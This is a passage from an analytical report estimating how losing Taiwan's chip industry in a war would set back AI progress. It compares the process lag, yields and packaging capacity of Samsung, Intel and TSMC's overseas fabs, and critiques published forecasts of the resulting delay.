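The paper's forecast includes neither a process lag nor these steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into ten events, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. One event is avoiding derailment by war, to which they gave 70%. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past 2042 at 75%:

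1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70

This number depends only on whether AI misses a deadline. Delays of two and twenty years count the same if both push AI past the deadline, and a delay that falls just short of doing so doesn't count at all.

The probability of missing the deadline implies a rough length for the delay. Suppose that without a war, transformative AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the last W years before the deadline. If a war comes early enough to matter and causes a delay of D years, the probability that AGI misses the deadline is D/W. The reply to the critic suggested that a delay of a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing AI past the deadline if it was likely to arrive in the last five or ten years, which implies a delay of 2.5 to 5 years. The paper's 75% implies 3.75 to 7.5 years, somewhat more than a handful. The risk of nuclear war does not explain the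 difference, because the paper gives nuclear war only a 70% chance of causing a long enough delay.

By the same method, an eight-month delay would have only a 7–13% chance of crossing the deadline, and the war factor would rise from 70% to between 95% and 97%. So the estimate depends heavily on the length of the delay, for which the paper gives no number.

The factor also combines different kinds of damage. The paper lists 13 ways an invasion, or the risk of one, could reduce TSMC's output or its supply to Western AI developers, from sabotage and missing spare parts to investors' reluctance to fund new fabs. All 13 concern the supply of chips rather than the quality of the processes that remain. Elsewhere the paper mentions damage unrelated to chips, since war could also kill or scatter AI researchers.

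The paper forecasts hardware progress as a separate factor, so a war that slowed hardware for decades would not change that forecast. The overall result also depends little on Taiwan, since removing all risk of war would raise it from 0.4% to just under 0.6%.

Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, uses a small simulation of two fictional AI companies. Each month, the companies add new computing power to what they already own, their production of computing power grows by a fixed factor, and their research advances by the square root of their total computing power. A user can lower the starting production to represent a drop in the level of the hardware trend, or lower the growth factor to represent a change in its slope. The companies keep their old chips, so losing new supply slows them gradually. But the model counts only total computing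 power, so it can't distinguish worse chips from fewer chips either.

### If Samsung's fabs stop too

The short estimates assume that the other foundries keep running. In Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, an analyst argues that an invasion would also cripple South Korea's chipmakers. Chip designers could then not count on Samsung, at least for chips from its Korean fabs. The LessWrong post on war timelines predicts that the United States would have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel can produce. If Intel is two generations behind and Arizona can supply only a few customers, most designers would face about twice the process lag they would at Samsung. The next chapter covers the broader dependence of fabs elsewhere on Taiwan.

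### From process lag to computing power per dollar

The estimates of one to five years also tend to count each year of process lag as a year of lost price-performance, which assumes a process share of 100%. The table applies the previous chapter's formula to the critic's gaps and to the 20-month figure, interpreted as a lag.

| Fallback | Process lag in years | Years lost if process share is 100% | If 50% | If one third |
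|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals 20 months behind | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Samsung, one generation behind | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–1.5 | 0.7–1 |
| Intel, two generations behind | 4–6 | 4–6 | 2–3 | 1.3–2 |

The paper forecasts that computing hardware will improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, with most of the gains coming from chip design. That would put the process share below 50%, which counts against using the 100% column. Moving to a Samsung process one generation behind would then cause a setback of less than 1.5 years.

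Transistor density gives a similar answer. Yadav and Reason quote 2020 figures of about 315 million transistors per square millimetre for 3nm and 185 million for 5nm, a ratio of 1.7. If performance per dollar fell by the same factor, it would take 1.3 years to recover at 49% growth a year. If a 3nm wafer also cost 30% more than a 5nm one, performance per dollar would fall only 1.3-fold and recover in eight months. Both estimates leave out differences in speed and power, which would make the loss larger.

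One estimate suggests the setback could be longer. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading AI model on older processes, such as those of the Chinese foundry SMIC, could cost anywhere from less than 10 times to 20 times as much. At 49% growth a year, making up a factor of 10 takes 5.8 years and a factor of 20 takes 7.5. These figures roughly match the 100% column for a foundry two or three generations behind. But Yadav and Reason do not show how they reached their estimate, and SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, is a worse fallback than Samsung or Intel.

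Delaying AI itself by a few years would require a much larger loss of computing power than losing one generation of process technology would cause. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-year delay means having about one-sixteenth of the expected amount. At that rate, a 1.7-fold drop in computing power per dollar causes a delay of only seven months, and even the 3.3-fold shortfall after a three-year pause would account for only about 16 months. Most of the "handful of years" would have to come from the shortage of chips.

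## The case for a setback of a decade or more

The estimates of a decade or more go back to an August 2022 episode of ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast. The guests were Eric Breckenfeld, director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade body, and Hassan Khan, who holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy. In the introduction to ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad wrote that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". In the conversation, Breckenfeld suggested that chipmakers trying to rebuild elsewhere could be "a decade behind, at least".

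Three arguments support such long delays. Much of the skill in chipmaking is held by TSMC's engineers and has never been written down. The companies that make chipmaking tools keep some of their best people beside TSMC's fabs. Schneider added, in a reply to a reader, that Samsung's and Intel's fabs could not produce chips without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace. If Schneider is right about the inputs, chip designers would have no other foundry to use, and the shorter estimates would be wrong.

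### Fifteen years of lost output

The 15-year figure describes how many chips the world would make, not how good the best available process would be. Schneider and Prasad do not explain how they reached it, and it's hard to reproduce from data on fab capacity.

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the SIA, found that Taiwan had 18% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022, counting wafers for chips of all kinds. World capacity had grown 81% in the previous ten years, so losing 18% would return it to about its 2019 level. If capacity had grown at the same rate since 2002, a return to the level of the early 2000s would mean losing about 70%, more than the 52% that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had together.

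The loss of advanced chips would be far larger than 18%, but nobody made those chips in the early 2000s, so the comparison doesn't work. It makes even less sense for computing power per dollar, because if that doubles every 2.5 years, going back 20 years would mean a 256-fold fall.

ChinaTalk's cost estimate is also high. Schneider and Prasad put the investment needed to replace Taiwan's chip industry in the trillions of dollars. But BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), published by Breckenfeld's employer, estimates that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. It puts the cost of making every major region self-sufficient in chips at $900 billion to $1.2 trillion. Newer fabs cost more, and three years is a minimum, but neither point brings the estimate close to 15 years.

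*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls the 15-year prediction "more apocalyptic" than the 20-month estimate. But the 15 years refer mainly to output, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade is closer to a process lag. He imagined that Taiwan suddenly lost electricity and companies started building fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Building them would take a few years at best, and the new fabs might not get good yields. His ten-year figure is for the worst case, in which the companies also have no access to Taiwan's engineers and must relearn much of what those engineers knew.

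If every chip designer had to use a process ten years behind, price-performance would be set back 3.3 years with a process share of one third, or five years with a share of one half. At the recent growth rate, computing power per dollar would fall by a factor of 3.8 or 7.4. But Breckenfeld meant new fabs with inexperienced staff, not fabs that already make advanced chips. He also credited Samsung with the same skill at getting high yields from difficult processes. So even in his worst case, chip designers could fall back on Samsung's existing process.

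### Knowledge that people carry

A process recipe gives settings such as temperatures and gas flows for hundreds of steps. Engineers also have to notice when yield drops, work out which machine or material caused it, and fix the problem without creating another. This skill is called tacit knowledge because they learn it mostly by practice and can't fully write it down.

Breckenfeld's comparison of TSMC's knowledge to the recipe for Coca-Cola fits secrets better than tacit knowledge, because a company can write a recipe down and keep a copy abroad. TSMC has done roughly this in Arizona. SemiAnalysis notes that the company had run its 4nm line in Taiwan for more than two years, and had fully tuned the settings, before transferring the process. Arizona is therefore evidence that a mature process can move, but little evidence that engineers there could develop the next one, or fix a process that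 was going badly, without help from Taiwan.

According to Khan, TSMC's leadership said engineers' help works best in person. An engineer flying to Arizona arrives two days later with jet lag, and a video call is a poor substitute for having the best engineers in the same room. In Taiwan, no two TSMC fabs are more than three hours apart by car.

Intel's difficulties show that money and long experience don't guarantee success. The company spent $13.8 billion on research and development in 2025, yet in its annual report for that year it acknowledged delays in its new process technologies and problems with performance and yield. It also warned that if it ever stopped developing leading-edge processes, the decision might be "effectively irreversible", given the decades of investment and know-how needed to compete. Intel knows the work firsthand, but these statements come from a part of the report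 where companies list everything that might go wrong, so the wording leans towards pessimism.

SemiAnalysis likewise thinks restoring advanced logic production "from zero" would take decades, though it gives no calculation. These warnings are a reason to expect a long delay for a country or company with no current expertise, but Samsung and Intel would start from their existing processes.

Some TSMC employees would also be available. The company has more than 83,000, 87% of them in Taiwan, which leaves about 11,000 elsewhere. BCG and the SIA put the staff of one fab at 3,000 to 6,000, so the employees abroad could in principle run two or three fabs, although some of them work in China and many aren't process engineers. If one in ten of those in Taiwan got out, that would add another 7,000. Breckenfeld calls retraining a whole engineering workforce "a generational effort", which is plausible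 for all of TSMC's staff. But rival foundries would need far fewer people to improve their yields, and would compete hard to hire those who were available.

### The toolmakers' staff

Part of what looks like TSMC's skill belongs to its equipment suppliers. Breckenfeld points out that ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, has teams next to TSMC's foundries, as does Applied Materials, an American toolmaker.

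Their employers, however, are outside Taiwan, and so is most of the knowledge of how to design and build the tools. The 15 largest equipment makers have factories in 17 countries, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. ASML trains people to operate EUV machines at a centre in Taiwan, but Lam Research, which makes etching tools, has opened a research centre in South Korea to work more closely with customers there.

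Khan expected many of the suppliers' staff to leave Taiwan and take their expertise to other fabs. Some people would be trapped, and those who left would need time to get new facilities running, but he still thought other countries' chip industries would gain from their arrival. This suggests a delay of perhaps a year or two. The delay would reach a decade only if the toolmakers lost most of those teams and could not train replacements.

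### Whether Samsung's and Intel's fabs need Taiwan

The trade figures may be weaker support for Schneider's claim about inputs than they first appear. A chart in Varadarajan and colleagues' report gives Taiwan 28% of the semiconductor materials industry, the largest share of any region, supposedly by the location of company headquarters. But the same report describes most of the leading materials companies as Japanese, American or European. The 28% is also suspiciously close to Taiwan's share of materials purchases, which SEMI, an industry association, puts at $21.7 billion in 2025, or 30% of the world market. So the 28% quite possibly reflects mostly what Taiwan's fabs consume. Losing those fabs would free up materials for everyone else.

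A list of suppliers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2021) is more useful, because it gives the main companies for each material and tool. The table shows the inputs for which CSET names a Taiwanese supplier or lists Taiwan as a producer, plus two groups of materials for comparison.

| Input | Taiwanese suppliers | Main suppliers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | GlobalWafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
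| Photomasks | TSMC, Taiwan Mask | Intel and Samsung make their own; Dai Nippon, Toppan and Hoya (Japan), Photronics (US) |
| Packaging substrates | Nan Ya | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan), Samsung (South Korea) |
| Electrochemical coating tools | Companies not named | US companies |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | None named | Japan, with about 90% of the market |
| Gases, wet chemicals, polishing materials | None named | US, Japanese and European companies |

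Taiwan is not the only source in any of these cases. Intel and Samsung have their own mask production. Wafers would be harder to replace in full because GlobalWafers, a major supplier, makes some of its wafers in Taiwan. But it also produces elsewhere, and in 2024 it was building a plant in Texas to supply Intel and Samsung, among others.

The packaging substrate, the small board that connects a chip to the circuit board, looks like the weakest point. BCG and SIA report that fires at a substrate plant in Taiwan in October 2020 and February 2021 worsened a worldwide shortage of packaging capacity. In its report for 2025, Intel still listed substrates among the industry's supply constraints. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that 85% of the chips sold by American companies are packaged in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia. A lack of substrates or packaging would delay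 finished products, but the fabs could still make logic dies.

Intel also depends on Taiwan because some of its most advanced products combine its own silicon with pieces, called tiles, that TSMC makes. If the supply stopped, Intel could not complete those products until it had redesigned the tiles for another foundry, which it expects would involve "a substantial delay". This would hurt Intel's own sales, but an AI company could still have a chip made at Intel's fabs if the design did not need a TSMC tile.

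Replacing an input takes time even when other suppliers exist, because a fab has to test the new material and may have to adjust its process. Published estimates of that time are rare. BCG and SIA give the example of C4F6, a gas that chipmakers use to etch some memory and advanced logic chips. A plant calibrated for C4F6 cannot switch to another gas. Suppliers in Japan, Russia and South Korea provide 88% of it. If one of those three suppliers permanently stopped producing it, output of NAND flash memory could remain limited for two to three years while others built new capacity.

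Two to three years is a reasonable upper estimate for inputs like wafers and substrates, which already have several large suppliers. Earlier disruptions were shorter. The 2011 earthquake in Japan affected a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production and three quarters of its hydrogen peroxide supply, and several fabs closed for months. But Taiwan's suppliers might not recover as Japan's did.

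The evidence on inputs has gaps. CSET's list is almost six years old and assigns companies to countries by their headquarters, although a Japanese or American company may make its product in Taiwan. Entegris, an American supplier, was building a $500 million plant for chemicals and polishing materials in Kaohsiung in 2024, mainly to serve advanced fabs. The list also doesn't cover the suppliers' own suppliers. A single EUV machine contains about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 companies, 27% of them in Asia. A small part whose only maker is in Taiwan could cause more trouble than anything in the table. But Schneider doesn't name one, and a company that lost such a part would have strong reason to find another source quickly.

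Dependence on Taiwanese inputs is therefore a good reason to expect a severe drop in output at fabs abroad, but not a ten-year lag in their process technology. Samsung's engineers would still know how to run their best process when the missing material arrived, though the wait would slow their work on the next one.

### Plants abroad without Taiwan

At the time of the ChinaTalk discussion, the United States made no logic chips below 10nm. TSMC now makes 4nm chips in Arizona, with early yields that compare well with Taiwan's. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that by 2032 more than 40% of capacity below 10nm would be outside both Taiwan and South Korea. That forecast is probably too high, since it included Intel's planned fab in Germany, one of the projects Intel later delayed or cancelled. Even so, a company rebuilding after a war today would have more to build on than Breckenfeld could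 assume in 2022.

Governments would also pay to build fabs faster. In peacetime, the US CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a 25% tax credit, and a government facing the loss of nearly all new AI chips would presumably spend much more. Political pressure would shorten some of the delays. American permits, for example, take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, partly because Taiwan sets a maximum time for certain approvals. Extra money could also pay for several fabs at once, but it would do less to shorten the time that new staff need to raise yields.

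But the plants abroad have not yet had to run without Taiwan. As of December 2025, SemiAnalysis found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had no facility in Arizona, so the fab still relied largely on suppliers and engineering in Asia. Three of the five main construction companies came from Taiwan. Local supply has also caused problems. TSMC runs its own gas system in Taiwan, but in Arizona it buys gases from Linde's plant, and an outage at that plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

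In June 2026, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said Taiwan's supply chain was still unmatched by those that South Korea and Arizona were trying to build (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). Wei has an interest in that view, but SemiAnalysis's account of Arizona supports it.

Arizona's fabs might manage without the full Asian supply chain, even if no other matches it. Suppliers in Japan and South Korea could keep shipping to them if the war did not reach those countries. Losing the engineers in Taiwan who solve problems for the overseas plants would be more serious. Without them, Arizona might keep running its existing processes but would struggle to expand or to introduce new ones. Samsung and Intel would be less affected, because they develop their processes with their own engineers, mostly outside Taiwan. A ten-year process lag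 would affect the whole industry only if both companies also lost the use of their advanced fabs for years, for instance because the war spread to South Korea and Intel could not replace some essential input.

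## How far Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad are behind Taiwan

The alternatives to Taiwan's fabs are up to five and a half years behind on transistor density, the share of dies that work, and experience making large AI chips for outside customers. Two to three years is a fair estimate for the best of them. Process names don't reflect this gap, because Samsung and Intel both started volume production of what they call 2nm-class processes in 2025, the same year as TSMC.

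### The processes on offer in late 2026

**TSMC in Taiwan.** *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, quotes C.C. Wei as saying that the 2nm process, N2, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 with good yield, though he gave no yield figure. N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% a quarter earlier, and TSMC expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. Nvidia's newest AI chips, the Rubin series, use 3nm, but TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) reports that Apple and Nvidia have already booked TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below. Losing Taiwan today would mainly cut AI designers off from 3nm, but losing it in 2028 would probably cut them off from 2nm.

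**TSMC in Arizona.** The first fab makes 4nm chips, the same generation as Nvidia's Blackwell. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. But SemiAnalysis points out that most of the early output was AMD and Apple dies of about 100 square millimetres, while Nvidia's dies of nearly 800 square millimetres were still made in Tainan. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so the comparison overstates Arizona's performance. TSMC has since begun making Blackwell dies in Arizona too.

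TSMC is installing equipment in a second Arizona fab and plans to start volume production of 3nm chips there in the third quarter of 2027. A 3nm fab in Japan should follow in 2028. Arizona's lag behind Taiwan will grow from less than three years for 4nm to nearly five for 3nm.

Samsung began mass production of its first 2nm process in South Korea in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts the yield near 55%, too low for the foundry to profit from the process. That figure comes from press reports, not from Samsung.

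Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, will run a later version of the 2nm process, and reports conflict on when production will start. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported an early start. But in November, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that trial operations would begin the next month and mass production in 2027. Tom's Hardware gave the same schedule in August, so the September report probably describes preparatory runs at most.

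Taylor's main customer is Tesla. Samsung finished its version of Tesla's AI5 chip in July (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). TSMC makes its own version. Only Samsung will make the successor, AI6, and Tom's Hardware reports that a late test run on the 2nm line has delayed volume production by about six months, to late 2027. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, thinks the yield at Taylor will also affect possible 2nm orders from Broadcom. TechSpot reports that Google is considering Samsung for a key part of its AI chips. The data-centre AI chip for which Samsung already has a firm order, Groq's LP30, uses the older 4nm process.

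Intel's best process, 18A, reached volume production in late 2025. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) from July, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said 18A yields were "ahead of expectations", but didn't say what the yields were or what Intel had expected. Intel had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake PC processor by roughly half since January and expected to cut another 20% by the end of the year. A fall that steep suggests that yields started low. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that 18A costs were down 40% by another measure by October, but that the foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter.

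Intel's 18A products are little evidence of how well the process would work for large AI dies, because Panther Lake and the first 18A server processor both consist of several small dies. Outside customers provided $293 million of the foundry's $5.8 billion revenue in the second quarter, or 5%. 18A-P, the version of the process that Intel hopes to sell them, has only reached risk production, the early runs before a process is fully proven (Intel, 2026).

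**Rapidus**, a Japanese company with government backing and technology from IBM, plans to start volume production of 2nm chips on Hokkaido in 2027. It has no commercial process yet, so it is not a current fallback.

The table uses TechInsights' early 2025 estimates of transistor density in the most tightly packed logic cells of 2nm-class processes. The Arizona figure is the older estimate for TSMC's 5nm generation. Each power figure comes from the manufacturer and is relative to a different predecessor, so those figures aren't directly comparable between rows.

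| Foundry | Best process in volume | Start | Million transistors per mm² | Yield | Power efficiency claimed | AI chips and outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | N2 | Q4 2025 | 313 | "Good", no figure | 25–30% less power than its 3nm | Apple; Nvidia has booked capacity |
| TSMC, Arizona | N4 | Q4 2024 | About 185 | 4 points above Taiwan in 2024, on small dies | Up to 22% better than its 5nm | Nvidia, AMD, Apple |
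| Samsung, South Korea | SF2 | 2025 | 231 | Near 55% (press reports) | 8% better than its 3nm | Samsung's own phone chip; Groq on 4nm |
| Samsung, Taylor | None yet; 2nm planned | 2027 | No estimate | No figure | No figure | Tesla |
| Intel, US | 18A | Late 2025 | 238 | "Ahead of expectations", no figure | Up to 15% better than Intel 3 | Mostly Intel's own processors |
| Rapidus, Japan | None yet; 2nm planned | 2027 | No estimate | No figure | No figure | None in volume |

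### Why the ranking depends on the measure

Being first with a new process has been a poor guide to who leads. Samsung announced in June 2022 that it had started 3nm production, about six months before TSMC, but TSMC won nearly all the large customers for that generation. Intel already makes some Panther Lake chips with High-NA EUV machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns, while TSMC will wait until 2030, when Wei expects the machines to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Wei denied that waiting would put TSMC at a disadvantage, and the density estimates support him so far.

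N2 fits about a third more transistors into a given area than 18A or Samsung's 2nm does. But a real chip mixes dense logic with faster, less dense logic and memory cells. At a conference in early 2025, Intel and TSMC reported almost the same memory density for 18A and N2, about 38 megabits per square millimetre. AI dies contain a lot of this memory, so a design would probably grow by less than a third if it moved from N2 to 18A.

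The density figures also affect a calculation in an earlier chapter, which used a 2020 forecast of 315 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 3nm process. TSMC says N2 is at least 15% denser than its main 3nm version, which implies that the 3nm version has at most about 270 million. Going from 3nm back to 5nm would then reduce density by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

TechInsights expected Intel's 18A to be the fastest of the three 2nm-class processes, and TSMC's N2 to use less power than Samsung's. 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC planned to introduce this only with A16, the process after N2. Without a public test of the same large design on both 18A and N2, it is hard to tell what the difference would mean for an AI chip. Intel still buys dies from TSMC for some of its most advanced products,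 so either 18A is not better in every respect or Intel can't make enough of it.

Customers' choices are probably the best evidence of overall quality, because they reflect yield, price and design support as well as the transistors. The shortage at TSMC gives customers a strong reason to look elsewhere, and some are, but TSMC's foundry revenue is still about 11 times Samsung's. That ratio overstates the technical gap, because customers also value TSMC's experience and capacity.

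### A tolerable defect rate for a phone chip

A standard simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer and that any defect ruins the die it hits. If there are D defects per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres has yield

Y = e^(−A·D)

A phone chip covers about one square centimetre and a large AI die about eight, so the AI die's yield is the phone chip's yield raised to the eighth power. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of the phone chips work but only 20% of the AI dies. Doubling the defect rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a good phone chip about 10% more expensive and a good AI die 2.2 times as expensive.

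Designers reduce this problem by including spare parts. Nvidia's H100 has 144 blocks of cores, but the standard data-centre version needs only 132, so up to 12 can be defective. The fourth column below assumes that such blocks cover 70% of the die and that only defects in the remaining 30% ruin it. The last column divides the cost of a good die with spares by its cost at 0.1 defects.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 100 mm² | Yield, 800 mm² without spares | Yield, 800 mm² with spares | Relative cost of a good 800 mm² die with spares |
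|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 89% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 79% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 62% | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 1% | 24% | 3.3 |

The last row matches Samsung's reported 55% yield if that figure is for a die of about 100 square millimetres. This is a reasonable guess because Samsung's first 2nm product was a phone processor, but a larger die would imply a lower defect rate. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies without defects. With the small die's yield still at 55%, a common correction for clustering, Y = (1 + A·D/2)^(−2), raises the yield of the large die without spares from 1% to 7%.

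If the logic die is again a fifth of the finished chip's cost, a die that costs 3.3 times as much raises the total cost by 46%. If the chip's price rose by the same percentage, price-performance would be set back by almost a year at its recent growth rate. If the designer added only the extra cost in dollars to the price, the setback would be about half a year, because components make up less than half the price of an AI chip. The setback would shrink as Samsung reduced its defects, but at first it could be as large as the setback from a less advanced process.

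Designers could also divide the chip into smaller dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 400-square-millimetre die without spares has a yield of 45%, more than twice that of a die twice the size. The manufacturer can test the dies and discard the bad ones before joining the rest, but then each chip needs more packaging.

### Counting the gap in years

The process lag is easiest to measure with TSMC's own history. TSMC began volume production of 5nm in spring 2020, 4nm in 2022, 3nm in December 2022 and 2nm (N2) in late 2025. The gaps here are measured back from the start of N2 production. Measuring from today would add a year to every gap, because N2 is a year old.

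TSMC's Arizona plant runs the same 4nm process as Taiwan, so its lag can be calculated from the dates Taiwan introduced each process. Taiwan had 4nm about three and a half years before N2. Since 4nm is a refined version of 5nm, the lag can also be counted from the start of 5nm, which gives five and a half years.

Transistor density gives one estimate of how far Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC. TSMC's density rose from about 185 million transistors per square millimetre at 5nm to 313 million at 2nm in five and a half years, or 10% a year. At that rate, Intel, at 238 million, is 2.9 years behind, and Samsung, at 231 million, is 3.2 years behind.

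The gaps look smaller when measured by speed and power. If TechInsights was right about 18A's speed, Intel has no lag in speed. Samsung claims that its 2nm process is 8% more power-efficient than its 3nm process, while TSMC claims that N2 uses 25–30% less power than its 3nm process. Samsung's 2nm process may therefore be closer to the improved 3nm versions that TSMC introduced in 2023 and 2024, one to two years before N2.

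| Fallback | Years behind TSMC's 2nm | Years behind TSMC's 3nm | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, 4nm | 3.5–5.5 | 0.5–2.5 | Whether to date 4nm from its own start or from 5nm |
| TSMC Arizona, 3nm (planned for Q3 2027) | 3 | 0 | Same process, so no range |
| Samsung, 2nm | 1–3 | 0–1.5 | Smaller gap in power than in density |
| Intel, 18A | 0–3 | 0–1.5 | Fast transistors but lower density |

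An AI chip spreads its work over thousands of arithmetic units, so density and power matter more than the speed of a single transistor. A lag of about two years for Intel and two to three for Samsung is therefore a better working estimate than the low end of either company's range. If process improvements account for a third of price-performance gains, a lag of two to three years would set price-performance back eight to twelve months, not counting any loss from lower yields. Measured against 3nm, which the leading AI chips use now, the lag would be about a year.

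Higher manufacturing costs in Arizona would add little to the cost of a chip. In the transcript by 张, TSMC estimates that its overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026. Less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity is abroad, so making a wafer there probably costs it more than in Taiwan, by at least a fifth of the wafer's selling price. But if TSMC raised the wafer price by 20%, a chip whose logic die makes up a fifth of its cost would become only about 4% more expensive.

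AI designers might not be able to get the best process. Intel's immediate priority is to increase the supply of its own Xeon server processors (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). Most of Samsung's fabs make memory, and Wei has said that TSMC's American fabs can't supply all its American customers even in the long run (Rißka, *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*). In the first year or two after losing Taiwan, many AI chips would therefore have to come from 4nm lines in Arizona and South Korea. TSMC already makes Blackwell in Arizona, so Nvidia would have a finished design for those lines, but it would have to adapt its chips for Samsung's.

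Samsung's Taylor fab could later make 2nm available to more AI designers. Samsung wants it to process 50,000 wafers a month, and each wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres. A yield of 24% would give about 770,000 good dies a month, and 62% would give about two million. Tesla has first claim on part of this capacity, and full production is still some time away.

Published roadmaps suggest the gap will widen little, if at all, before 2029. TSMC plans volume production of its next full generation, A14, in 2028. Intel has committed to high-volume production of its 14A process in the same year, after risk production for its own products in late 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung has moved its 1.4nm process to 2029. If all three keep to schedule, Intel will again be level with TSMC by process name, and Samsung will be about a year behind.

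Intel's schedule deserves some doubt. In July, the company said 14A had fewer defects and better transistors than 18A had at the same stage, but 18A was expensive in its first year. In April, Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) mentioned several customers evaluating 14A. Intel released a nearly final design kit in October, but its results that month named no new outside customer for high-volume production. Wei dismisses Samsung's chances too. When Korean media suggested that Samsung might catch up within ten years, Wei answered "Dream on" and said people had predicted the same ten and twenty years earlier. Wei runs a competitor, but the prediction was wrong both times.

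### Packaging outside Taiwan

The logic dies would also need packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS, they sit beside the HBM on a layer of very fine wiring. TSMC measures these packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a standard lithography machine can expose at once, about 860 square millimetres. Wei said in October that TSMC had five-reticle packages in volume production and that he believed no other company could make them. TSMC is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions.

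Blackwell, an older design, needs less area. Each chip has two dies of nearly 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of about 110 each, which together cover roughly 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles. A company that could reliably make packages of that size could supply something like Blackwell, but not the largest chips that TSMC's customers are planning.

TSMC has kept volume production of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan, so Blackwell dies made in Arizona are shipped there to be made into finished chips. If Taiwan were cut off, those dies would be useless until another company could package them. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona but has not opened one. Amkor, a large American packaging company, has agreed to work with TSMC there. It broke ground on its own Arizona plant in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028. Amkor also has advanced packaging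 plants in South Korea, which could help sooner if the war did not reach them.

Intel is the strongest alternative for packaging. Its EMIB technology joins neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges inside the package substrate, instead of placing one large silicon layer under the whole chip. Intel has used EMIB for years to attach HBM to some of its own products, and has packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. A newer version for large AI chips, EMIB-T, has a growing backlog of orders, and Intel says yield and reliability are meeting their targets. Customers plan to begin volume production in 2027. TechSpot reports that Google is already working with both TSMC and Intel on packaging. If EMIB-T arrives on time, Intel's packaging lag would be roughly a year, shorter than the process lag of most of the fallback fabs.

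Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and has its own packaging technology, so in principle it could produce an entire AI chip in South Korea. But it has much less experience than TSMC in making large AI packages for outside customers. Samsung's full plan for Taylor, Texas, included an advanced packaging plant, but the company has since narrowed the project, so dies made there may have to be packaged elsewhere.

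Nvidia's most practical early option would probably be to make Blackwell dies in Arizona, buy HBM from South Korea and have Intel package them together in New Mexico. Intel's EMIB packaging needs a different arrangement of connections from TSMC's CoWoS, so Nvidia would have to alter the dies and test the new package. Groq's processors avoid this problem because they keep their working data in memory on the logic die and need no HBM. That memory takes up far more space than HBM per bit, so a large model has to run across many chips.

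Designers could also switch to smaller packages with one logic die and fewer memory stacks. A dollar might then buy nearly as many operations per second, since the dies would be the same. But the chips would have to exchange more data over slower links outside the package, and much of the lost performance would not show up in FLOP/s per dollar.

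## How much of the gain in computing per dollar comes from the process

The best processes at Intel and Samsung are two to three years behind TSMC's. How much computing power per dollar AI designers would lose by switching to them depends on how much of the growth in price-performance comes from better processes. Earlier chapters used one third as an example. Estimates based on chip prices, production costs and breakdowns of past gains range from about a quarter to a half.

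### From Hopper to Blackwell without a new node

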